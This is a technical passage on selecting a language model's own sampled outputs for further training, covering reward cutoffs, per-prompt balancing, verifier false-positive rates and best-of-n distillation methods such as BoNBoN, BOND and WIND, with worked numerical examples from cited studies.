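Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the cutoffs came from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The learning rate falls because language models quickly overfit small datasets. On IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English benchmark, Gulcehre and colleagues drew 100 translations per sentence. These are the average reward-model scores after training, on a scale from 0 to 100:

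| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on human translations | 70.9 |
| One sampling step, no cutoff | 71.9 |
| One sampling step, four fine-tuning stages | 77.8 |
| Two sampling steps, three fine-tuning stages | 83.1 |

Most of the gain from the first sampling step came from the cutoffs, since unfiltered samples added only 1.0. Reinforcement learning on a similar amount of data reached 71.6 and lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by nearly 8 points, while ReST left BLEU unchanged.

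Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. They preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They favoured a single sampling step, although a second step raised the reward-model score further. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the translations moved away from those of the starting model.

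They had also noticed two flaws in the reward model. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's score, and scores varied much more among translations that people rated poorly than among good ones. The second flaw is especially risky when the cutoff is high, because the wide variation can let some poor translations pass a cutoff that most good ones fail.

### When a higher cutoff gives worse data

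The earlier example, in which 2% of candidates have a true quality of −2 but score 5, shows what can happen as the cutoff rises.

| Cutoff | Candidates kept | Bad share of kept data | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 1.0 | 25% | 8% | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 6% | 35% | 3.74 | 0.31 |
| 4.0 | 2% | 90% | 4.94 | −1.57 |

If a developer raised the cutoff in stages, the mean score would rise every time, while true quality would peak early and then collapse. This is easy to check in ReST because sampling and fine-tuning are separate steps. Before training on each subset, the developer can have a few hundred of its responses judged independently, and stop raising the cutoff when judged quality stops rising.

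The figures in this table don't depend on N. With a fixed cutoff, drawing more candidates gives more data of the same quality, whereas with top-1, true quality fell when N rose from 16 to 64.

### Easy prompts supply most of the examples

One cutoff applies to all prompts, but their score levels differ. Suppose that each prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, as in the earlier Gaussian example, and that they average 2 for an easy prompt and 0 for a hard one. With 16 candidates per prompt, the results are:

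| Cutoff | Kept, easy prompt | Kept, hard prompt | Ratio | Chance that the hard prompt contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76% | 24% | 3 | 1% |
| 2.5 | 36% | 4% | 9 | 53% |
| 4.0 | 8% | 0.2% | 34 | 96% |

At a cutoff of 2.5, the easy prompt supplies about nine times as many examples as the hard one, and raising the cutoff makes the imbalance worse.

As with the pooled top-K rule, whether this harms the data depends on the cause of the two-point gap. A threshold of 2.5 keeps 20% of the two prompts' candidates overall, so a fair comparison is with keeping the top 20% for each prompt. If the gap reflects real quality, the threshold gives better data, with a mean true quality of 2.62 compared with 1.99. If the gap is only an offset in the reward model, the threshold gives worse data, at 0.81 compared with 0.99, because most of its examples come from the prompt where it is least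 selective. Even if the gap is real, the new model is trained on few examples of hard prompts.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance between difficulty levels in MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset of mathematics solutions filtered for correct answers. The hardest of the five levels had the most original problems but only 10.5% of the solutions. The dataset had no new solutions for 51.1% of the problems at that level.

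### Ways to even out the prompts

#### Standardising the scores for each prompt

A developer can replace each score s with (s − m) / d, where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, and then apply one cutoff to the results. The reinforcement-learning method GRPO rescales rewards this way, as Gupta and Joshi describe. For prompts A and B from the first section, a standardised cutoff of 0.7 keeps candidates 5, 2 and 7 for A and 3 and 7 for B. The plain cutoff of 1.0 also kept five responses, but four of them answered prompt A. The standardised cutoff does lower the mean score of the kept responses, from 1.58 to 1.46.

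Standardising works badly when one score is extreme. If candidate 3 for prompt A scored 8 instead of −0.3, the mean would rise to 2.06 and the standard deviation to 2.32, and candidate 3 would be the only response to pass. The rule then behaves like top-1 on the prompts where top-1 is riskiest. Standardising also magnifies tiny differences when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good.

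#### Quantile cutoffs

A cutoff at a percentile of each prompt's own scores is top-k selection under another name, since the 90th percentile of 100 candidates leaves the best 10. Gulcehre and colleagues tried this because a single cutoff can leave the harder sentences with no training data. Scores rose with the percentile up to about the 90th and then levelled off. They also tried a cutoff between the mean and the maximum score for each sentence,

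τ = γ · (maximum) + (1 − γ) · (mean),

and raised γ from stage to stage. With γ = 0.5, this keeps the same five responses to prompts A and B as the standardised cutoff, and an extreme score distorts it in the same way. Both variants gave results similar to those of the single cutoff. The comparison used reward-model scores, however, so it doesn't show that the translations were equally good.

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the pooled scores doesn't reduce the imbalance, but it keeps the amount of data steady as the model improves. A fixed cutoff becomes less strict as scores rise. With a cutoff of 2.5, the share of a prompt's candidates that are kept grows from 4% to 14% when their average score rises from 0 to 1.

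#### A cap on each prompt

The simplest remedy is to limit how many responses each prompt can contribute. In the example with 16 candidates and a cutoff of 2.5, a cap of two reduces the easy prompt's advantage from about 9:1 to about 3:1. The cap removes examples from easy prompts but adds none for hard ones. If more responses pass than the cap allows, the developer should choose among them at random, because taking the highest-scored ones would favor overrated responses.

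#### More attempts at hard prompts

Tong and colleagues instead kept sampling until hard problems had enough correct solutions. For one dataset, they aimed for 40 correct solutions to every problem. For the other, they made the number proportional to difficulty, with up to 192 for the hardest problems. They limited the number of attempts, so sampling stopped on problems the model kept failing. Each dataset had about 590,000 examples, and models trained on them did better on average over six benchmarks than models trained on the same number of solutions from sampling every problem equally often.

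Later work uses similar schemes. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example that starts with 2 attempts per problem, then makes 10 and then 100 for the harder ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning and reports especially large gains on the hardest prompts.

Small differences between these remedies are difficult to measure. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compared models trained on all eligible solutions, on the best one, or on a targeted mixture. In the first run, the model trained on all solutions got 60.1% of easy and medium problems right, and the model trained on the mixture got 42.9% of hard ones right. With a different random seed, the figures were 55.7% and 37.0%. A developer therefore needs several runs of each recipe before trusting a difference of five points.

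### Keeping nothing when every response is bad

Top-1 and top-k always keep at least one response per prompt. Suppose a prompt is so hard that its candidates average −2 in both score and true quality. With 16 candidates and Gaussian error, top-1 keeps a response with an expected quality of −0.75, which is worse than a random response to an average prompt. A cutoff of 2.5 rejects all 16 candidates about 99% of the time.

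Standardised and quantile cutoffs mostly lose this advantage because they compare a response only with others to the same prompt. Adding a minimum score to a per-prompt rule can restore it. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), for example, a teacher model writes several explanations of what a user will choose next. Each explanation's score is how much it raises a scoring model's log-probability of the user's actual choice. The researchers keep the best explanation only if its score is above zero. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, so the cutoff has the same meaning for every prompt. An ordinary reward model has no such reference point, so a minimum score can be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

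A threshold removes a prompt from the training data when none of its responses pass, so developers should count these prompts. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of models that too readily endorse what users say they did, reports how many prompts had no passing response out of five. If most of the removed prompts come from one topic or language, the filter is changing the mix of the training data as well as its quality.

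### Lucky results

Gulcehre and colleagues warn that a threshold can favour outcomes with high variance when results depend partly on chance. Suppose a software agent can take a cautious approach that always earns 6 points, or a gamble that earns 10 points one time in five and otherwise 0. The cautious approach earns three times as much on average, but a cutoff of 8 keeps only successful gambles, so the model learns to gamble. Top-1 selection among several attempts has the same weakness.

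They set this problem aside for translation, which they treated as deterministic because the same translation always gets the same score. But scores can still vary by chance when a language model scores the same response differently each time, or when an agent's environment is random. A developer can reduce this variation by scoring each response several times, or running the same plan several times, and applying the cutoff to the average. Correct guesses are harder to remove. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and a filter that checks only the final answer will keep those guesses along with sound reasoning.

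### Rewards that are only right or wrong

When an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, there is no cutoff to tune, because every cutoff between 0 and 1 selects the same responses. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Beyond Human Data*. Their method, ReST-EM, samples solutions, keeps those that pass the check, and fine-tunes the original base model on them. They drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data.

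Training the model on one of its own correct solutions per problem, chosen at random, worked better than training it on human-written solutions to the same roughly 5,000 math problems. The gains from the full method were largest on problems that the base model solved 25% to 75% of the time.

#### How many wrong answers get through

Checkers also make mistakes. Let a be the model's success rate on a prompt, f the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts (its false-positive rate), and t the share of correct answers that it accepts. The share of wrong answers among those kept is

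(1 − a) f / ( a t + (1 − a) f ).

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give this formula for t = 1, meaning that the checker never rejects a correct answer. On that assumption, the wrong shares are:

| Model's success rate | f = 2% | f = 10% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| 20% | 7% | 29% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 66% | 85% |

The same checker can therefore give clean data on easy prompts and mostly wrong data on hard ones. As a rough guide, half of the kept answers are wrong when the model's success rate about equals the checker's false-positive rate.

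Real checkers cover this whole range. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems, while a language model acting as the checker accepted 33.6%. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a simple mathematics checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer cut this to 28, and later changes, including a stricter comparison of numbers, cut it to zero. Even if those 120 cases were a random sample of wrong answers, zero errors would be compatible with a true false-acceptance rate of up to 2.5%. If 5% of sampled answers were correct, a 2.5% rate would still make about a third of the kept answers wrong.

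Rejecting correct answers also raises the wrong share, because it removes good examples and leaves the bad ones. With a success rate of 20% and f = 10%, lowering t from 100% to 50% raises the wrong share from 29% to 44%. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

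#### Why extra attempts bring in more errors

Drawing more samples for a given prompt doesn't change the expected share of wrong answers among those that pass. But it brings in harder prompts, which would otherwise contribute nothing. Rao and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce at least one passing and one failing answer, and had human experts review the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong for problems needing 2 attempts, 35% for those needing 3 or 4, and 49% for those needing 5 to 8. Two language models also reviewed the answers, but even the better one found only about half as many errors as the experts, so a developer shouldn't rely on a language model alone for this check.

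Extra attempts at hard prompts therefore improve the balance of the data but also add more wrong answers. Showing the model the correct answer and asking for a solution that reaches it has the same two effects. Singh and colleagues tried this in early experiments and saw a large increase in solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

The share of responses that pass can warn a developer which prompts to distrust. If a share p of the responses to a prompt passes and the checker accepts every correct answer, the estimated share of wrong answers among them is

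f (1 − p) / ( (1 − f) p ).

With f = 10%, this is 11% when half of the responses pass, 33% when a quarter do and 78% when an eighth do. If only one in 16 passes, the checker's mistakes alone could explain the passes, and the developer should drop the prompt or check the answer another way. Pass rates based on a few samples are unreliable, so this test works better on groups of similar prompts.

#### When wrong answers do little harm

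The kept answers can improve the model even when most of them are wrong. If the checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t / f. With t = 100%, f = 10% and a success rate of 5%, two-thirds of the kept answers are wrong, but a model that copied the data exactly would improve from 5% to 34% correct. Selection helps as long as t is larger than f. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for reinforcement learning, where checker errors mainly slow learning if t is larger than f, but training makes the model worse if f is larger.

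This reasoning assumes that the checker accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. If it accepts one kind much more often, such as wrong answers with a certain keyword, training makes that kind more common, as in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

### Adjusting the cutoff during training

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, choose the cutoff and the sampling temperature again in every round. For each prompt, they calculate a balance score,

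min( n′ / n*, 1 ) · n′ / n,

where n is the number of responses kept, n′ is the number of different correct responses among them, and n* is the target number per prompt. The first factor rewards having enough correct examples, and the second penalises wrong ones. In their mathematics experiments, n* was 6. If 16 of 64 candidates are correct, keeping only two correct ones gives a balance score of 0.33, keeping all 64 gives 0.25, and keeping 12 of which 9 are correct gives 0.75.

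At the start of each round, the method tries combinations of temperature and cutoff on 600 training problems and picks the one with the highest average balance score. It then uses them to select training data from 64 solutions per problem. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a score between −1 and 1 from a model that judges each step of the reasoning. Over nine rounds, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.1, and the cutoff fell from 0 to −0.1 after the first round and stayed there. A low temperature helps a weak model find correct answers, but a stronger model needs a higher one to keep its answers varied.

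The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two mathematics tests:

| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: temperature 1.0, cutoff 0 | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Fixed: temperature 1.1, cutoff −0.1 | 40.4% | 18.2% |
| Adjusting only the cutoff | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Adjusting only the temperature | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| Adjusting both | 53.8% | 27.8% |

The settings the method chose for its final round gave the worst results when used from the start, which supports changing them during training. But temperature accounts for most of the gain on GSM8K, and the cutoff changed only once, so this is weak evidence for adapting the cutoff. The method's advantage was also smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, for which Zeng and colleagues report 61.6% on GSM8K and 29.2% on MATH, compared with 60.2% and 28.2% for the best alternative.

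The cutoff values probably don't transfer to other projects. Under the published formula, a correct answer always has a total reward of at least 0, so lowering the cutoff from 0 to −0.1 should add almost only wrong answers. That would reduce the balance score, so the code may combine the two rewards differently.

The balance score also requires knowing which responses are correct. Correctness is easy to check against known answers, but 64 responses to each of 600 prompts require 38,400 judgements for every temperature tested. A developer with only a noisy reward model could not collect that many human judgements in every round, and using the reward model's own scores instead would hide the errors that the cutoff is supposed to control.

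## Training a model to imitate best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling gives higher-scoring responses than a single draw, but it requires generating n responses for every prompt. Best-of-n distillation moves this extra sampling to training, with the goal of producing a model whose single response has the same distribution as the best of n responses from the old model. The simplest version is top-1 selection followed by fine-tuning. Because the target distribution has an exact formula, a developer can calculate how far a given n should move the model, and other methods can use the candidates that top-1 discards.

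### The target distribution

Let F(y) be the score quantile of response y, the share of the original model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. The best of n independent responses lies below quantile u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is n u^(n−1), the weight used in earlier sections, so if π₀ is the original model, the best-of-n distribution is

π_n(y | x) = n F(y)^(n−1) π₀(y | x).

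At n = 16, the very best responses become almost 16 times as likely, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Every response below the 83rd percentile becomes less likely.

The win rate against the original model, judged by score, is the average of u under this density:

∫₀¹ u · n u^(n−1) du = n / (n + 1).

The same result follows from drawing n + 1 responses and setting one aside, since the one set aside is the best of them with probability 1/(n + 1). The KL divergence from the original model is the average of log(n u^(n−1)). The average of log u under this density is −1/n, which gives

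KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Win rate by score | KL from the original model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 2.50 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Both formulas assume that no two of the sampled responses tie. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The win-rate formula, n/(n + 1), is also an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing. The same limit applies when an automatic checker marks half of a model's answers correct.

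The error in the KL formula is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the error at n = 16 is below 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers. For prompts such as one asking for the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found that it clearly overstated the KL for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model even when n was about 20.

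### Comparison with a threshold

A threshold that keeps a share w of the responses to a prompt gives a KL of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. Keeping the top quarter moves the model by log 4, or 1.39 nats, and wins 87.5% of the time. Best-of-7 has the same win rate at only 1.09 nats, but it needs seven candidates for each training example, while the threshold needs four.

A single cutoff for all prompts also moves the model further on hard prompts than on easy ones. In the earlier example, a cutoff of 2.5 kept 36% of the responses to an easy prompt and 4% of those to a hard one. A model that imitated the kept responses exactly would have a KL divergence from the original model of about 1.0 nats on the easy prompt and 3.3 on the hard one. With best-of-n, the KL divergence is the same on both prompts.

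### Is best-of-n the best trade-off?

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found that the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL is proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(cF(y)), where a larger c means stricter selection. Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, at just under one percentage point, and is about 0.01 points at n = 16. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for expected reward, under simplifying assumptions and with n growing exponentially with response length.

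In both results, the score that selects a response also decides whether it wins. The win rate and KL at n = 16 are then the same for every reward model, however bad. The true win rates are very different:

| Reward model | Win rate by score | KL | Win rate by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 94% | 1.84 | 94% |
| Gaussian error, ρ = 0.5 | 94% | 1.84 | 83% |
| The same, plus 2% bad responses with high scores | 94% | 1.84 | 62% |
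| Scores unrelated to quality | 94% | 1.84 | 50% |

The claim that best-of-n is optimal therefore doesn't apply to true quality when the reward model is noisy. With the 2% of bad responses, a threshold that keeps the top quarter gives a mean true quality of 0.69, while best-of-n reaches at most 0.57 for any n, even though best-of-n has the better trade-off by score.

A low KL also does not guarantee that the model's style has stayed the same. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found large differences in response length between models, which their KL estimates did not reflect.

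### Fine-tuning on the winners

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning on best-of-n samples reproduces π_n exactly. At n = 16, however, it discards 15 of every 16 scored responses. It also weights every winner equally, although about 5% of winners fall below the 83rd percentile, where π_n makes responses less likely than the original model does. Training on one of these winners still raises its probability, and this noise averages out only over a lot of data.

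Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that fine-tuning on the best of eight samples improved only marginally on the starting model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that fine-tuning on best-of-n samples gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *RAFT* got larger gains from the same kind of data, but over many rounds.

### BoNBoN: learning from the worst sample too

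BoNBoN, the method that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch propose, also trains on the lowest-scored candidate:

1. Draw eight responses to each prompt from the original model and score them.
2. Keep the best, y_w, and the worst, y_l.
3. Train on a weighted sum of two losses. One is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on y_w, and the other is the contrastive loss below.

( log π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x) − c_n )²

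The contrastive loss comes from a method called IPO. Like DPO, it compares how much the two responses' probabilities have changed, but it aims for a fixed gap c_n. Under the best-of-n distribution, the average gap is

c_n = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.15 for n = 8, so the developer doesn't have to tune it. Almost all of the gap comes from the worst response. On average, the log-probability of the best response should rise by 1.20 nats and that of the worst should fall by 16.95.

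The contrastive loss needs the fine-tuning loss because a model can reach a gap of 18.15 by making both responses less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls further. The lost probability must then go to other responses, and in practice it went to very long ones. The fine-tuning loss prevents this by keeping the best response likely. A weight of only 0.005 on the fine-tuning loss made the two losses contribute about equally.

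Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They compared it with DPO and IPO models, some trained on the original preference data and others on the same best and worst samples as BoNBoN. On dialogue, BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85%, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates had moved much further from the original model, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The experiment used the same reward model to select samples and measure win rates, so it shows that BoNBoN imitates best-of-8 well but doesn't test what happens when the scores are wrong.

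### Using the quantile as a reward

Taking the logarithm of the best-of-n density gives

log π_n(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (n − 1) log F(y) + log n.

The best-of-n distribution also solves a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is log F(y), where F(y) is the quantile of response y, and the penalty is KL divergence multiplied by 1/(n − 1). Choosing n therefore sets the strength of the penalty, which is 0.067 at n = 16. The developer can train on any response whose quantile they can estimate, including responses that best-of-n sampling would have discarded.

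The log-quantile reward mostly penalizes low-ranked responses. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds less than 0.1. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) conjectures that this shape and the use of ranks instead of raw scores make the method harder to exploit. As with top-1 selection, though, ranks protect only against scoring errors that leave the order of the responses unchanged. In the 2% example, the bad responses still rank first and earn the highest reward.

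#### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues use this reward directly. They sample a set of responses to each training prompt from the original model and record the scores. As the model generates new responses during training, they estimate each one's quantile as the share of recorded scores below its own. They then maximise the objective with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Changing n requires no new samples, because n appears only in the formula.

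The quantile estimates need a fair number of samples. In a test that generated film reviews and rewarded positive sentiment, the estimated score distribution stopped changing noticeably after about 200 samples per prompt, but training with only 32 samples per prompt still gave competitive results.

Amini and colleagues also tested the method on summarisation, with n = 100. They trained against a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters and evaluated with a separate one with 6.9 billion. Their method beat ordinary PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at higher ones. Best-of-100 sampling from the original model outscored every trained model at every temperature. Scores from the separate evaluator are better evidence than scores from the smaller reward model would be, though the two may share errors.

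#### BOND: two divergences and a moving reference model

Sessa and colleagues estimate quantiles the same way but measure distance from the target differently. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_n ‖ π), is large when the trained model misses responses that best-of-n would give. Minimising it is the same as fine-tuning on the winners, and can spread the model too widely. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_n), is large when the model gives responses that best-of-n would avoid. Minimising it leads to the log-quantile reward, and can make the model's answers too uniform. BOND therefore minimises a weighted sum of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence.

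An experiment on news summarisation with a T5 model compared ways of training it to imitate best-of-n sampling, estimating each quantile from 16 samples. For n of 4, 8 and 16, weighting the forward and backward divergences equally reduced both. The resulting model's responses ranked about as high by score as those from a model trained on the backward divergence alone. Fine-tuning only on the best-of-n winners did worse.

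A large n makes the target expensive to sample and magnifies errors in the estimated quantiles. The practical version, J-BOND, therefore imitates only best-of-2, but of a reference model that follows the trained one. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw one response from the model in training and two from the reference model.
2. Fine-tune on the better of the two reference responses.
3. Give the model's own response a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both reference responses, and 0 otherwise.
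4. Use this reward in a reinforcement-learning update, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
5. Move the reference model's weights a small step, such as 2%, towards those of the trained model.

The value −log 16 makes the reward correct on average for a median response. Such a response scores below both reference responses a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

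For a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, moving the reference gradually gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with a clearly lower KL from the original model. Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND with standard reinforcement learning at four penalty strengths, and J-BOND had the better trade-off between reward and KL. Its best checkpoint scored 54.2% on GSM8K and 31.2% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against 45.4% and 26.6% for the best checkpoint from standard reinforcement learning. These gains matter because they were measured without the reward model. In side-by-side comparisons judged by Gemini on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, J-BOND's advantage was only 0.01 to 0.03 points.

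### Small selections compound

A moving reference model works because taking the best of m samples from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-mn from the original model. For example, if a response is at quantile F under the original model, such a model for best-of-2 places it at quantile F² and multiplies its density by 2F. Taking the best of two samples from that model multiplies the density by a further 2F², which gives 4F³, the weight for best-of-4. With a fixed score and perfect imitation, five rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-32 but use 10 samples per prompt instead of 32.

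Mistakes multiply in the same way. These are the results for the 2% example:

| Round of best-of-2 | Equivalent n | KL from the original | Bad responses | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 4% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 8% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.20 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.84 | 28% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.50 | 48% | −0.19 |

In every round, the new model's samples outscore its predecessor's two-thirds of the time, and its KL from its predecessor is only 0.19 nats. These per-round KLs add up to 0.97 nats, but the final model's KL from the original model is 2.50 nats. A developer should therefore measure KL from the original model rather than from the previous round's model.

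Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) show in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-n training, without any pull towards the original model, converges to a model that gives only top-scoring responses, so no other model can outscore it more than half the time. They also analyse a version that blends the original model back in after every round by averaging log-probabilities.

Mixing in a small share of the original distribution slows the growth of n but doesn't stop it. Under the no-ties assumption, a blend of 10% original and 90% best-of-2 in each round is equivalent to best-of-21 after five rounds, instead of best-of-32. Growth stops only if the original's share is above half. At two-thirds, n settles at 2.

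The paper's method, WIND, approximates the same end point with less computation. It draws two responses per prompt, compares them, and uses regression to move the model's log-probabilities towards a target that combines the current model, the original model and the result of the comparison. One comparison per response is enough because regression averages over many noisy results.

Yang and colleagues ran three rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 20,000 prompts per round. WIND's score on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.99 to 8.20, while the score of a J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 to 7.78. This is modest evidence for WIND, because the differences are small and Yang and colleagues implemented the J-BOND variant themselves.

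### Distilling the choice of n or keeping it adjustable

Best-of-16 sampling requires 15 extra generations for every answer. Distilling it with 16 candidates for each of 10,000 training prompts takes 160,000 generations once, so distillation uses less compute after roughly 11,000 answers, ignoring training itself. Some products can't use best-of-n at all because it needs complete answers to choose between. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live voice agent that must start speaking before its answer is complete. The developers found the agent's lowest-scoring turns in real conversations, sampled alternatives, and trained the agent with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored ones.

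However, distillation fixes n in the model's weights. If user complaints show that n = 16 was too strict, a developer who selects at inference can change it to 4 the same day, or use a different n for each kind of prompt. After distillation, the developer has to retrain or return to an earlier checkpoint, so it helps to distil in small steps and save the model after each one.

Two methods make selection at inference easier to adjust. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use logged responses to estimate how well each n would perform. A developer can then choose the n with the highest estimate, or the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over no selection, which is safer when data are scarce. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates for each answer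 to one plus a Poisson variable. The average number of candidates need not be an integer, so a developer can adjust the strictness of selection continuously. If scores are uniformly distributed, the resulting distribution is within 0.007 nats of the one that best trades off score against KL divergence.

#### Evidence from robot control

Two studies of robot control compared selection at run time with a distilled model, and selection did better in both. In *Generative Value Classifier* (2026), the distilled model eventually matched best-of-n selection on one task, at 96% success, but learned more slowly. On a second task, best-of-n reached 91% and no setting of the distilled model worked. On a third, the distilled model peaked at about 30% before declining, while best-of-n rose to 40%. Best-of-n can choose only among actions the original model proposes, whereas this distilled model learned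 directly from the value estimates and could move towards actions outside the data.

*FASTER* (2026) instead trained a model to copy the selected actions, which is closer to top-1 fine-tuning. The trained model also did substantially worse than selection at run time. The paper attributes this to the scoring function changing during training, which kept changing the actions the model had to copy. That problem should be smaller for language models trained against a fixed reward model.

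#### A theoretical comparison on bit strings

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025; presented at a 2026 conference) compares the two approaches mathematically. The task is to produce a string of T bits. One learner fine-tunes on example responses. The other trains a reward model on the same number of scored responses from an unchanged base model, then applies best-of-n. The base model must have at least some minimum chance of producing a correct response to each prompt.

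If the examples are perfect and the model class can represent the correct rule, fine-tuning needs a number of examples that grows only with log T, where T is the response length. Best-of-n can need a number of examples proportional to T when only the last bit of the response counts, so longer responses favour fine-tuning.

The result can reverse when either condition fails. If no model in the class matches the correct rule exactly, fine-tuning can end with zero reward even though some model in the class would get every final bit right. This is partly because the model always sees the correct earlier bits in training but continues from its own mistakes in use. Fine-tuning also weights every bit equally, even if only the last one counts. If the class is finite and contains the correct rule but the examples don't follow it, fine-tuning can need a number of examples proportional to T, while best-of-n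 does not.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suits the first case and best-of-n the others. Their comparison doesn't settle which approach works better with a noisy reward model. Reward-filtered data is imperfect, so it seems closer to the cases that favour best-of-n, but the results for those cases show only that fine-tuning can fail on some tasks, and the reward model in the theory is trained on correct labels.

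#### Doing both

If a developer applies best-of-n to a distilled model, the two values of n multiply. Best-of-4 from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-64 from the original model, where mean true quality in the 2% example is −1.00. An n that was safe for the original model may therefore be too large after distillation.

If the developer plans to keep using best-of-n at inference, they can train the model for it from the start. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and that the variety becomes more valuable as n grows. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) gives a training rule that samples several responses, forms every possible group of k, and credits each response with the highest score in every group that contains it. With scores of 1, 2 and 5 and groups of two,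 the totals are 7, 7 and 10. The response that scored 2 gets no more credit than the one that scored 1, because the user would see the response that scored 5 instead of either one whenever it was available. This objective still depends on the score, so it can train the model to occasionally produce an overrated response, which best-of-n will then pick.

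## Choosing a best and a worst sample as a preference pair

The methods so far mostly ignore low-scored candidates, except for BoNBoN, which also trains on the worst of eight samples. A developer can instead keep the highest-scored and lowest-scored candidates for each prompt as a preference pair, with the higher-scored one marked as better. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) named such pairs in *West-of-N* (from "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N") and used them to retrain the reward model. Other developers train the language model itself on the pairs, usually with DPO.

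A wide score gap makes it less likely that random error has put the two responses in the wrong order. It doesn't help if the reward model consistently overrates responses with a particular fault. The pairs with the widest gaps can also be poor training data even when their order is right.

### Retraining the reward model on its own pairs

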